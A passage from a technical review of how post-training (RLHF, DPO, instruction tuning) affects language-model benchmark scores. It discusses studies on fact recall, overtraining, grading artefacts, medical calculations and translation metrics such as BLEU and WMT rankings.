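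## Training experiments that vary one ingredient

Ai2's tables show at which stage of training a score fell, but each stage changes the data and the method and adds more training at once. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one of these and hold the rest fixed, which makes it easier to trace a lower score to its cause. Most of these experiments use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because training larger ones repeatedly is expensive.

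### Scores during RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues tracked benchmark scores during RLHF. They first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with 3 billion parameters, on ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT. They then applied RLHF using helpfulness and harmlessness preferences that Anthropic had collected for its own models in 2022.

Lin and colleagues mainly used rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each prompt. The data source and training method stayed the same, so the benchmark scores show how one model's performance changed as its reward increased.

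Reading comprehension (F1 on SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation (BLEU on WMT 2014) kept dropping as the reward rose. Accuracy rose at first and then fell on a group of multiple-choice tests that the paper calls common sense, including ARC and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Whether a developer measured a gain or a loss in common sense could therefore depend on how long they trained the model.

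Lin and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of scores. They measured losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, not the base model, so the curves leave out any losses from the earlier tuning on ShareGPT. Those losses may have been large, since tuning on ShareGPT alone more than halved Llama 2 7B's TyDiQA score in Ai2's tests.

DPO and PPO also showed a trade-off between reward and benchmark scores. Rejection sampling gave a better trade-off than DPO, though Lin and colleagues call that comparison unfair because DPO doesn't optimize the reward directly. PPO training was unstable. With a KL coefficient below 0.05, it collapsed before the model reached its highest reward, and the researchers kept the best of three runs.

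Lin and colleagues then tried several ways of keeping the model close to its starting point: stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, penalizing changes to the output probabilities, and training only a small number of added parameters. Each reduced both the benchmark losses and the reward. A larger KL penalty in PPO only partly reduced the losses, much as OpenAI had found. They recommend averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF, with different weights for different layers. On Zephyr 7B, which was trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 F1 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2 BLEU.

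They also mixed pretraining text into the alignment training, as in PPO-ptx. Compared with simple averaging, this preserved reading comprehension better but common sense and translation worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the sample of text was too small to cover everything the model had learned. At most, they used four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is roughly 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pretraining collection. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens.)

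What the reward measures also affects the benchmark loss. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes PPO training with a hand-designed, multi-part reward. One part rewarded relevance to the request, and another treated different types of request differently. Removing parts of the reward increased the loss on SuperNI's language tasks.

### More instructions, fewer facts

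Instruction tuning alone can lower fact recall if the training set is large enough. In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 7B on increasingly large sets, up to 10 million examples. The 3-million set covered seven kinds of task, including translation, summarization, reading comprehension and factual questions.

In the table, the first five tests require the model to answer from memory. HotpotQA questions combine two or more facts. RACE is a reading test from school exams, XSum tests summarization, and Flores tests translation.

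| Test | Base model | After 3 million examples | After 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 21.6 | 15.7 |
| Natural Questions | 18.5 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Natural Questions, filtered | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| RACE (middle school) | 30.5 | 89.1 | 87.0 |
| XSum | 19.7 | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| Flores | 0.1 | 24.3 | 26.0 |

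The filtered rows better measure what the model retained from pretraining. The tuning data included about 79,000 questions from TriviaQA and 104,000 from Natural Questions, and some test questions overlap with these, so a tuned model can answer them from its tuning data. Dou and colleagues therefore selected test questions without such overlap. Tuning on 3 million examples seems to have done almost no harm on the full TriviaQA test, but the score on the filtered questions fell by 12 points.

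The filtered TriviaQA set is small, apparently 254 questions. Even so, the drop after 3 million examples is three standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and the drop after 10 million is almost five. The filtered Natural Questions scores are too low to show much, since the drop from 7.8% to 5.0% is about ten questions out of 357.

The gains on the other tests come partly from following the format better. A base model that scores 0.1 on Flores is not treating the prompt as a translation task, and a score of 30.5% on RACE is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

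Dou and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely forgotten how to give short factual answers. They tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on fact questions only. They tuned another on 3 million instructions that included no fact questions, then on the fact questions. If the instructions had changed only the model's answering habits, the second round of tuning should have restored them.

| Test | Base model | Fact questions only | Other instructions, then fact questions |
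|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| Natural Questions, filtered | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 16.1 | 7.1 |

The second copy stayed far below the first on all three tests. This is much stronger evidence of lost knowledge than a before-and-after score, because both copies had practised the answer format just before the test. Dou and colleagues call the forgetting irreversible, but a single attempt at recovery isn't enough to show that. Training on more pretraining text, for example, might bring some of the facts back.

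InstructGPT and Tülu 2 were fine-tuned on far less data than this, so the 10-million result is weak evidence of how much fact recall a typical chat model loses.

### Longer pretraining, larger losses

The same post-training can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Ai2, saved at many points during pretraining. They tuned each copy on the same data, either Anthropic's preference data or an Ai2 instruction dataset. For each copy, they used the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that gave the best result on the tuning task.

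The base model improved steadily throughout pretraining, but its tuned copies did not. After tuning on Anthropic's data, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token copy performed about as well as a tuned copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. HellaSwag and PIQA scores also fell. These results are averages of three tuning runs. Training the copies to handle images had a similar effect on PIQA, so the decline isn't limited to tuning on chat data.

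These copies come from a single run in which the learning rate declined over time, so the later copies had both more pretraining and a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. They then tuned the models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. Since models this small do badly on most benchmarks, they measured how well the tuned models still predicted ordinary web text.

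At any fixed learning rate, tuning harmed the model's predictions of web text more the longer the model had been pretrained. Beyond some point, the extra harm outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining, and the tuned model's predictions got worse. A lower learning rate delayed that point but could leave the model worse at the task it was being tuned for. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for the tuning task each time, longer pretraining still eventually worsened the predictions of web text for four of the six tuning datasets.

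Adding random noise to the parameters produced the same pattern, without any tuning data. Springer and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why. The model is a network made of two d × d matrices multiplied together, which learns features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². If random noise with variance γ² is then added to every parameter, having learned that feature adds 2dγ²σ to the error. The net effect is

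change in error = 2dγ²σ − σ² = σ(2dγ² − σ)

Learning a feature therefore raises the error after the noise if the feature's strength σ is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2, so learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the error after the noise by 3, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Long pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so eventually each new one raises the error after the noise.

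This derivation can't predict when a real model will reach the threshold, because language models are not linear and post-training changes parameters systematically. It does show that a base model can keep improving while becoming easier to damage. This complicates comparisons between generations of models, since even with identical post-training, a newer chat model may regress more than an older one because its base model had more pretraining.

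### What ordinary DPO cost two chat models

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary DPO lowered scores on general benchmarks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct separately on Anthropic's helpfulness data (about 44,000 pairs) and its harmlessness data (about 43,000 pairs), using the same settings each time. Both were already finished chat models, so the measured losses come from further training and exclude any from the earlier training that turned the base models into chat models.

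The table gives the change in points after three passes through each dataset.

| Benchmark | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.6 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −9.9 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −2.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.1 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −3.7 | −5.5 | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −8.6 | −8.3 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
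| Average | −5.4 | −5.4 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen on average, although the two models are similar in size and had the same training data. Llama's losses on GSM8K are more than five standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. The HumanEval results are much weaker evidence because the test has 164 problems, so a fall of 3.7 points is a difference of six problems.

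Kim and colleagues scored MMLU and ARC by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, so longer answers can't explain the drops on those tests. Changes in style could have caused some loss on IFEval and GSM8K, which require written answers.

Ordinary DPO on a random 5% of the pairs lowered benchmark scores much less. Llama's average fell by 2.1 points with the helpfulness data and 1.1 with the harmlessness data, while Qwen's fell by 1.1 and 0.7.

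### Eight runs of the same DPO recipe

Most of these experiments report one run or the average of a few. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on a single recipe with eight random seeds and tested three narrow skills after 180 training steps. The subject was company filings with the US financial regulator.

The recipe used length-normalized DPO, which compares two answers by their average log-probability per token. Ordinary DPO uses the sum, so length affects the comparison. Yuan also added a term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer, and trained only 0.034% of the parameters.

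The data contained two kinds of preference pairs. In 447 pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the other 200, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool.

The three tests had 160 questions each. In the extraction test, the model had to copy a company's stock symbol, a section number and a filing date from a passage into a fixed format. In the JSON test, it had to write a tool call in JSON, a structured data format. In the routing test, it had to classify a user's request by replying with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. All scores are percentages, and the baseline is an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

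| Skill | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON output | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan used an equivalence test to decide whether a skill had been preserved. An ordinary significance test can provide evidence of a loss, but it may miss one if there are too few questions. For an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a tolerance, here 5 points in either direction, and counts a skill as preserved only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. Yuan required this of both intervals in the table and also required at least seven of the eight seeds to be within 5 points.

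Extraction met every criterion. JSON output lost only 3.52 points on average, but it failed because one interval reached −5.31, so the loss could still exceed the 5-point tolerance. Routing failed by a wide margin for every seed. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the seeds before fixing the analysis plan, but the other six give nearly the same averages, with −0.21 for extraction, −3.33 for JSON output and −32.50 for routing.

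The absence of a skill from the preference data did not by itself predict a loss. Neither extraction nor routing appeared in that data, yet extraction was preserved and routing lost 30 points. JSON tool calls appeared in 171 of the training pairs, and their score still fell.

Yuan suggests that the output format may matter more. Most of the preference pairs reward long prose, and a bare label is very different from that. But familiarity with the material could also have helped on extraction, since at least 81 of its 160 questions shared a company and section with a filing used in the preference data.

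Routing and JSON output may also have been fragile because the model had learned them recently, from few examples. The starting model had just undergone a short round of instruction tuning on 862 examples, which included tool calls and routing labels but nothing in the extraction format. Three tasks are too few to choose between these explanations.

The experiment also includes no run that drops the added term for preferred answers or uses different preference pairs, so it shows that this recipe reliably damages routing but not which part causes the damage.

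Strict matching nearly produced a false result for extraction, because around the middle of training the model often wrote "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". The model averaged 61.6% under strict matching and 98.8% under a scorer that accepted both forms. In routing, by contrast, most of the errors were wrong choices, which no change to the scorer would fix. At the end of training, 25.8% of the model's routing answers were valid labels for the wrong kind of request, and 10.6% were not valid labels.

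### Distance, data and model size

The best way to test whether distance from the starting model matters is to hold the data fixed. Dou and colleagues did this with LoRA, which, like QLoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters. After training on the same 3 million examples as a fully tuned model, the LoRA model scored 33.4% on the filtered TriviaQA questions, almost the same as the base model and 12 points above the fully tuned one. But it learned less, scoring 78.8% on the middle-school RACE questions compared with the fully tuned model's 89.1%. It also did slightly worse than the fully tuned model on the unfiltered TriviaQA test, perhaps because it had memorized fewer answers from the tuning data.

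Limiting the number of trained parameters doesn't always prevent losses. Yuan's model lost 30 points on routing with almost all of its parameters frozen. Losses also don't always grow as training continues. Average routing accuracy dropped to 58.7% around the middle of the run and recovered to 63.6% by the end, even as the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers kept widening.

The effect of the amount of data is hard to separate from the effect of how far training moves the model from its starting point, because a model that trains on more examples also goes through more updates. This applies to both Dou and colleagues' experiment and the comparison between all of Anthropic's pairs and a random 5% of them. Dou and colleagues' set of 10 million examples also added new kinds of task, such as writing database queries. Repeating a small dataset until it matched the number of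 updates from a large one would help separate these causes.

The choice of preference data can reverse DPO's effect on benchmark scores. Ai2's DPO stage for Tülu 3 raised the 8B model's MMLU and GSM8K scores, while Kim and colleagues found that DPO lowered both for another chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO alone therefore can't explain the losses. The age of the preference data is one likely reason for the difference. Kim and colleagues used Anthropic's pairs, in which the preferred answers came mostly from the company's 2022 models, and training Llama 3.1 to favour those answers may make its own answers worse. Ai2 used answers from newer models. The two experiments also started from different chat models, so the data may not be the only reason.

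These experiments provide less evidence about large models. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a 7B model, and Springer and colleagues did not find their effect in a 7B OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. That model may not have had enough pretraining for its size. OLMo-1B was pretrained on 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 430 for the 7B model, and it began to get worse at about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which nobody has established, the 7B model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Llama 3 8B, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, is not far below the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to get worse.

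The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over than their size. The size is hard to predict because OpenAI and Anthropic found opposite trends as their models grew. Current post-training also differs from the recipes in these experiments, none of which included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage at which all four Olmo 3 chat models lost fact recall.

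## Independent tests of released models, including translation

Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can still compare the base and chat versions that developers release. These tests cover much larger models than most training experiments do, but the results can mislead if the tester treats the two versions differently. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*) reported that chat models scored up to 33 points lower than their base models in school mathematics. But they sampled and marked the two kinds of model differently, which probably explains much of the gap. The yearly WMT translation evaluations rank chat models without their base models, so a high rank doesn't show whether post-training lowered a model's score.

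### OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models

Ye, Chen and colleagues ran an early outside test of the models that led up to ChatGPT, reported in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). They tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks, including reading comprehension, finding names in a text and judging the opinions in reviews. Scores did not rise steadily from older models to newer ones. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like but weakened the models on some tasks.

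Three of the six models descend from a fourth, code-davinci-002, which was trained on ordinary text and program code. OpenAI fine-tuned it on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had given full marks, to make text-davinci-002. OpenAI then trained text-davinci-002 with PPO to make text-davinci-003, and optimized that model for chat to make gpt-3.5-turbo.

The table shows F1 scores for reading comprehension. SQuAD 1.1 is the original version of the benchmark, without unanswerable questions.

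| Model | Last training step | SQuAD 1.1, zero-shot | SQuAD 1.1, three examples | SQuAD v2, zero-shot | SQuAD v2, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining | 83.1 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 82.9 | 68.7 | 83.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 67.2 | 89.6 | 65.9 | 88.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat training | 54.9 | 80.0 | 54.5 | 79.0 |

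Without examples in the prompt, the score falls at every step. With three examples, the PPO model beats the fine-tuned model it came from by about six points on both tests, so PPO doesn't seem to have damaged its reading comprehension. Ye and colleagues point out that gpt-3.5-turbo tends to answer in full sentences, which often contain the right answer but lose points under automatic scoring. Its exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 26.7% to 61.4% once the prompt included three short example answers.

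The base model's scores are imprecise because Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions per dataset, compared with up to 1,000 for text-davinci-002 and the full datasets for the two newest models. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The few-shot differences between the base model and text-davinci-003 could therefore be due to chance, but gpt-3.5-turbo's 14-point deficit on SQuAD v2 is too large for that. Ye and colleagues suspect that gpt-3.5-turbo is also a smaller model. If so, its extra training may not have caused the deficit.

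One of the paper's claims about the base model is partly based on an error. Ye and colleagues write that, with three examples, the base model outperformed the other models by 10 to 20 points in reading comprehension. That is roughly true of exact match on SQuAD v2. On SQuAD 1.1, however, the base model's exact-match scores are identical to its F1 scores, so someone evidently copied the wrong row.

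Some of the clearer losses came before RLHF. In one test, the model judges what a laptop review says about a feature such as the battery. With three examples in the prompt, the base model got 97.0% right, text-davinci-002 got 85.4% and text-davinci-003 got 85.9%. On ACE 2005, where the model finds names in a text, F1 fell from 67.5 to 35.7 after fine-tuning and recovered to 54.1 after PPO. The 100 items used to test the base model may have been easier than average, but that can't explain why the model did as well or better after PPO than before it. Ye and colleagues did find lower scores after PPO on classifying film reviews and on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

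Post-training also had little effect on how easily an irrelevant sentence misled the models. When Ye and colleagues added a distracting sentence to the SQuAD 1.1 passages, the base model's three-shot score fell by 19 points and the PPO model's by 22.

### Twenty attempts at each problem

Munjal and colleagues compared eight much newer base models with their chat versions. The models ranged from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The comparison used pass@20, which gives a model credit for a problem if any of its 20 attempts is right.

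The table gives pass@20 percentages on GSM8K's 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Chat, zero-shot | Change | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | −1.7 | 83.3 | 85.8 | +2.6 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | −14.5 | 93.3 | 90.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | +5.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | −29.7 | 93.0 | 96.1 | +3.1 |
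| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | −30.7 | 96.2 | 97.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | −32.7 | 95.4 | 91.5 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | −26.7 | 97.1 | 95.8 | −1.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | −31.2 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, six of the eight chat models scored at least 14 points below their base models. With eight worked examples, no chat model scored more than four points below its base model. Munjal and colleagues suggest that chat models depend on particular prompts to reason well, while large base models reason well without them.

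The zero-shot scores are not a plausible ranking of mathematical ability. The smallest chat model scored 84.8%, 17 points more than Kimi-K2, which is over 1,000 times its size. Something about the zero-shot test evidently kept the larger chat models from getting credit for problems they could solve.

The answer format may be responsible. Munjal and colleagues told the chat models to write their reasoning and answer as JSON, and used a program to repair malformed output. The base models could write freely, and a helper model then extracted the first final answer. A chat model could therefore lose credit for an answer in an unexpected form, such as one with a unit attached, while the helper would have cleaned up the same answer from a base model. The eight worked examples may have helped mainly by showing the chat models what a short answer looks like.

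The base and chat models also produced their 20 attempts differently. For base models, Munjal and colleagues used CoT decoding, which takes the 20 most probable first tokens of an answer and continues each with the most probable text, so every attempt starts with a different token. For chat models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical.

Temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 0.05 the power is 20, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. The attempts will differ only where two tokens are almost equally probable.

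Varied attempts are a large advantage under pass@20. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88% when the attempts are independent and 10% when they are all identical. The base models' attempts were much closer to independent than the chat models' were, but not fully independent, since each base model attempt followed the most probable text after its first token.

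Sampling can't explain the whole zero-shot gap, because the chat models had the same disadvantage when their prompts contained examples and still scored up to 97.4%. With examples, Llama3-70B's loss was 3.9 points, about four standard errors in an unpaired comparison, so chance in the choice of problems is an unlikely cause. But the chat model came that close with little more than one real attempt against the base model's 20, so it may well be better at giving a single answer, which is what most users need. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left the test with identical sampling methods to future work.

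### A different grading program

Much of the apparent loss on Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems, disappeared when Munjal and colleagues marked the answers with a different program. These are the changes in points from base to chat model under the two programs.

| Model | Standard grader | Math Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
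| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Under the standard grader, Qwen3-14B's chat model scored 78.0% and its base model scored 88.8%. Under Math Verify, the chat model scored 84.4% and the base model 85.2%, a difference of 0.8 points, or four problems. Qwen3-8B showed no loss under Math Verify.

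Neither program is reliable enough to determine whether a model has lost a skill. When Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand, they found that Math Verify had failed to match two copies of the fraction 1/4 because they were written with different LaTeX commands. Both programs rejected the multiple-choice answer "C" because the reference answer put the letter in brackets. A loss that appears under only one grader should not count as a lost skill until someone has read the answers.

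The gains for the small models are more convincing, since the sampling method favoured the base models and both graders found gains. Llama3-3B's chat version gained at least 30 points. Some of the gain could still be due to formatting, because a 0.6B helper model had to copy out the base models' answers, which often contained LaTeX.

Munjal and colleagues also tested four chat models on Math Perturb Hard, a set of 279 problems altered so that the usual solution methods don't fit. Llama3-70B scored 59.8% on Math-500 but only 22.2% on the altered problems. They take such drops as a sign that instruction tuning doesn't produce robust reasoning. But they give no scores for base models on the altered problems, and those models might have dropped just as far, so the results don't show whether instruction tuning was the cause.

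### Repeated scores in the medical results

Munjal and colleagues found losses in medicine too, though some scores are suspect. They used MedCalc, a benchmark of about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a blood test. In zero-shot tests with step-by-step reasoning, the chat version of Llama3-3B scored 33 points lower than its base model, and the chat version of SmolLM-3B scored 23 points lower than its base model.

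Those two gaps are unreliable. The two base models come from different developers, yet their scores are identical in six of the seven question categories. Their overall scores are 62.1% and 61.9%, higher than the 51.7% of Llama3-70B's base model. They are also the only base models that did worse when the prompt contained a worked example, falling to 46.4% and 44.8%, while the other six improved. The most likely explanation is that at least one of the zero-shot rows belongs to another model.

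Another row of scores appears twice, once for the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example and once for the Qwen3-8B base model with none. It is unclear which model the scores belong to, so the comparisons that use them are also unreliable.

Another MedCalc test, without the request to reason step by step, shows larger losses, but all eight base scores are identical to those in the step-by-step test. Kimi-K2's base score is 76.2% in both tests, while its chat model scored 70.1% when asked to reason and 38.0% when not, so the apparent loss grew from 6 points to 38. The paper probably reuses the step-by-step base scores, in which case the larger loss partly reflects the benefit of reasoning.

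In the remaining zero-shot results with step-by-step reasoning, the chat versions of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B, Llama3-70B and Kimi-K2 scored 6 to 12 points lower than their base models, while DeepSeek-V3.1's scored 3 points higher. Varied guesses probably helped the base models, because questions about risk, severity and diagnosis often have a small whole number as their answer, and 20 different attempts can easily include the right one. The Qwen3-0.6B base model got 93.3% of the diagnosis questions right, compared with 68.3% for the Kimi-K2 chat model, but such a small model is unlikely to be better at diagnosis.

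### Knowledge of population statistics

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the base and chat versions of five models in the same way and found no overall loss. The models, which included Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, were tested on how well they know the statistics of the US population, such as how diabetes rates vary with age and income. Across 94 tasks based on four large surveys, the chat version's average score was equal to or higher than the base version's in all five pairs.

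The benchmark uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. In one format, the question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, its estimate for "yes" is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Plečko and colleagues average over different orders of the options because models can favour a particular position. In the other format, the model chooses a range, such as 20% to 25%, for the share of people who have used the drug.

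The score depends on D, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the survey's:

score = 100 × max(1 − D/D₀, 0)

D₀ is the distance from the truth of an estimate that requires almost no knowledge. For yes-or-no questions, it is the smaller of the distances for two estimates, 50% for everyone and either 0% or 100% for everyone, whichever is nearer the overall rate. If the true rate is 20% in every group, for example, 0% is the closer estimate. A model that estimates 30% is half as far from the truth, so it scores 50. Models that estimate 45% or 60% score 0.

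The lower limit of zero can hide losses, because a chat model can't score below a base model that already scores 0, even if its estimates get worse. Plečko and colleagues report that scores on several tasks rose from zero after post-training, while fewer fell, notably for DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3. Gains from zero raise the average but losses below zero don't lower it, so the comparison favours the chat models.

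The models also had little of this knowledge to lose. On the 94 tasks, the best chat model averaged only 17 out of 100 in the first format and 33 in the second. On a subset of 63 tasks, answering with the overall national rate for every group would score 46. The results are therefore weak evidence about subjects in which base models do well, but they count against the idea that post-training lowers every kind of score. Plečko and colleagues conclude that post-training makes no substantial difference to this kind of knowledge.

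### Why BLEU can penalize a good translation

The largest documented losses in translation are in BLEU scores. Plain PPO lowered InstructGPT's French-to-English score at every model size, and Lin and colleagues found that BLEU fell as RLHF continued. BLEU depends heavily on wording, so changes in wording could account for some of these losses.

For each length n from one to four words, BLEU takes pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference translation. A repeated sequence can't count more often than it occurs in the reference. The score is

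BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. It is there to stop a program from scoring well by translating only the easy words.

Suppose the French sentence is "La réunion a été reportée à la semaine prochaine" and the reference translation is "The meeting was postponed until next week". The table compares a wrong translation with a correct one, ignoring capital letters.

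| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed until next month | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 81 |
| They put the meeting off until next week | 5/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

The wrong translation scores 81 because only its last word differs from the reference, while the correct one scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. In a real test, the scoring program adds up the counts for all the sentences before calculating the shares, so a single sentence can't bring the score to zero. But a model that often words things differently from the human translator will still score low, even if every translation is right.

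Post-training changes how chat models write, so a lower BLEU score alone doesn't show that their translations got worse. If RLHF makes a model's translations more natural and less literal, its score can fall while the translations stay as good or get better. The score can also fall because the model makes more mistakes.

Newer metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations to predict how a person would rate a new one. They can treat "put off" as equivalent to "postponed" and penalize "next month" for changing the meaning. Some, such as CometKiwi, compare the translation with the source text and need no reference. WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics is subtitled "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust", as cited in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026).

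Anyone could find out how much of InstructGPT's BLEU loss reflects worse translation by using a trained metric to re-score the translations OpenAI released.

A developer can have a system write many translations and keep the one that a trained metric scores highest, which raises the score on similar metrics more than it improves the translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that do this. The warning was justified, since Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse than the top systems when people judged the translations.

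Researchers usually check these metrics against human judgment, which is not perfectly consistent either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that human raters differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. It also found that on some rating tasks, language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

### Chat models in the WMT evaluations

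Chat models and other post-trained models now translate very well by human standards. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators judged participants' systems, eight language models and four online translation services in 11 language pairs. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tower v2, a 70B language model that the translation company Unbabel tuned for translation, ranked first in eight of those pairs.

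*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, again using professional annotators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose chat model, was the best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs.

The 2025 test was also harder than OpenAI's translation test for InstructGPT, which used single sentences. The 2025 test used whole documents or long extracts, usually in segments of about 100 words, and the organizers selected difficult texts in three of the subject areas. They collected recent material to reduce the chance that models had seen it in training. Even the best systems had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

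These ranks show that post-training can leave a model with excellent translation skill. They don't rule out a loss, because the base models weren't entered. If annotators gave a base model 90 points out of 100, its chat version 87 and the best rival 85, the chat version would win despite having lost three points. Differences in pretraining can also outweigh the effect of post-training. When Rei and colleagues gave two families of models the same training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B translated worse than Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B.

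A direct test would give the base and chat versions of one model the same source texts and the same few example translations, and have people judge the results without knowing which version wrote them. Neither WMT nor *Tower+* includes such a pair. Google's FLAN results come closer to this design, with small gains in some languages and a small loss in English-to-Romanian, but they are for a 2021 model and use BLEU scores instead of human judges.

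WMT's 2026 evaluation puts even more weight on skills that post-training teaches, because the texts come with added instructions on how to translate them (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). A base model that translates well but ignores instructions would be at a disadvantage, so the results will be harder to compare with those of earlier years.

### Translation skill and general chat ability

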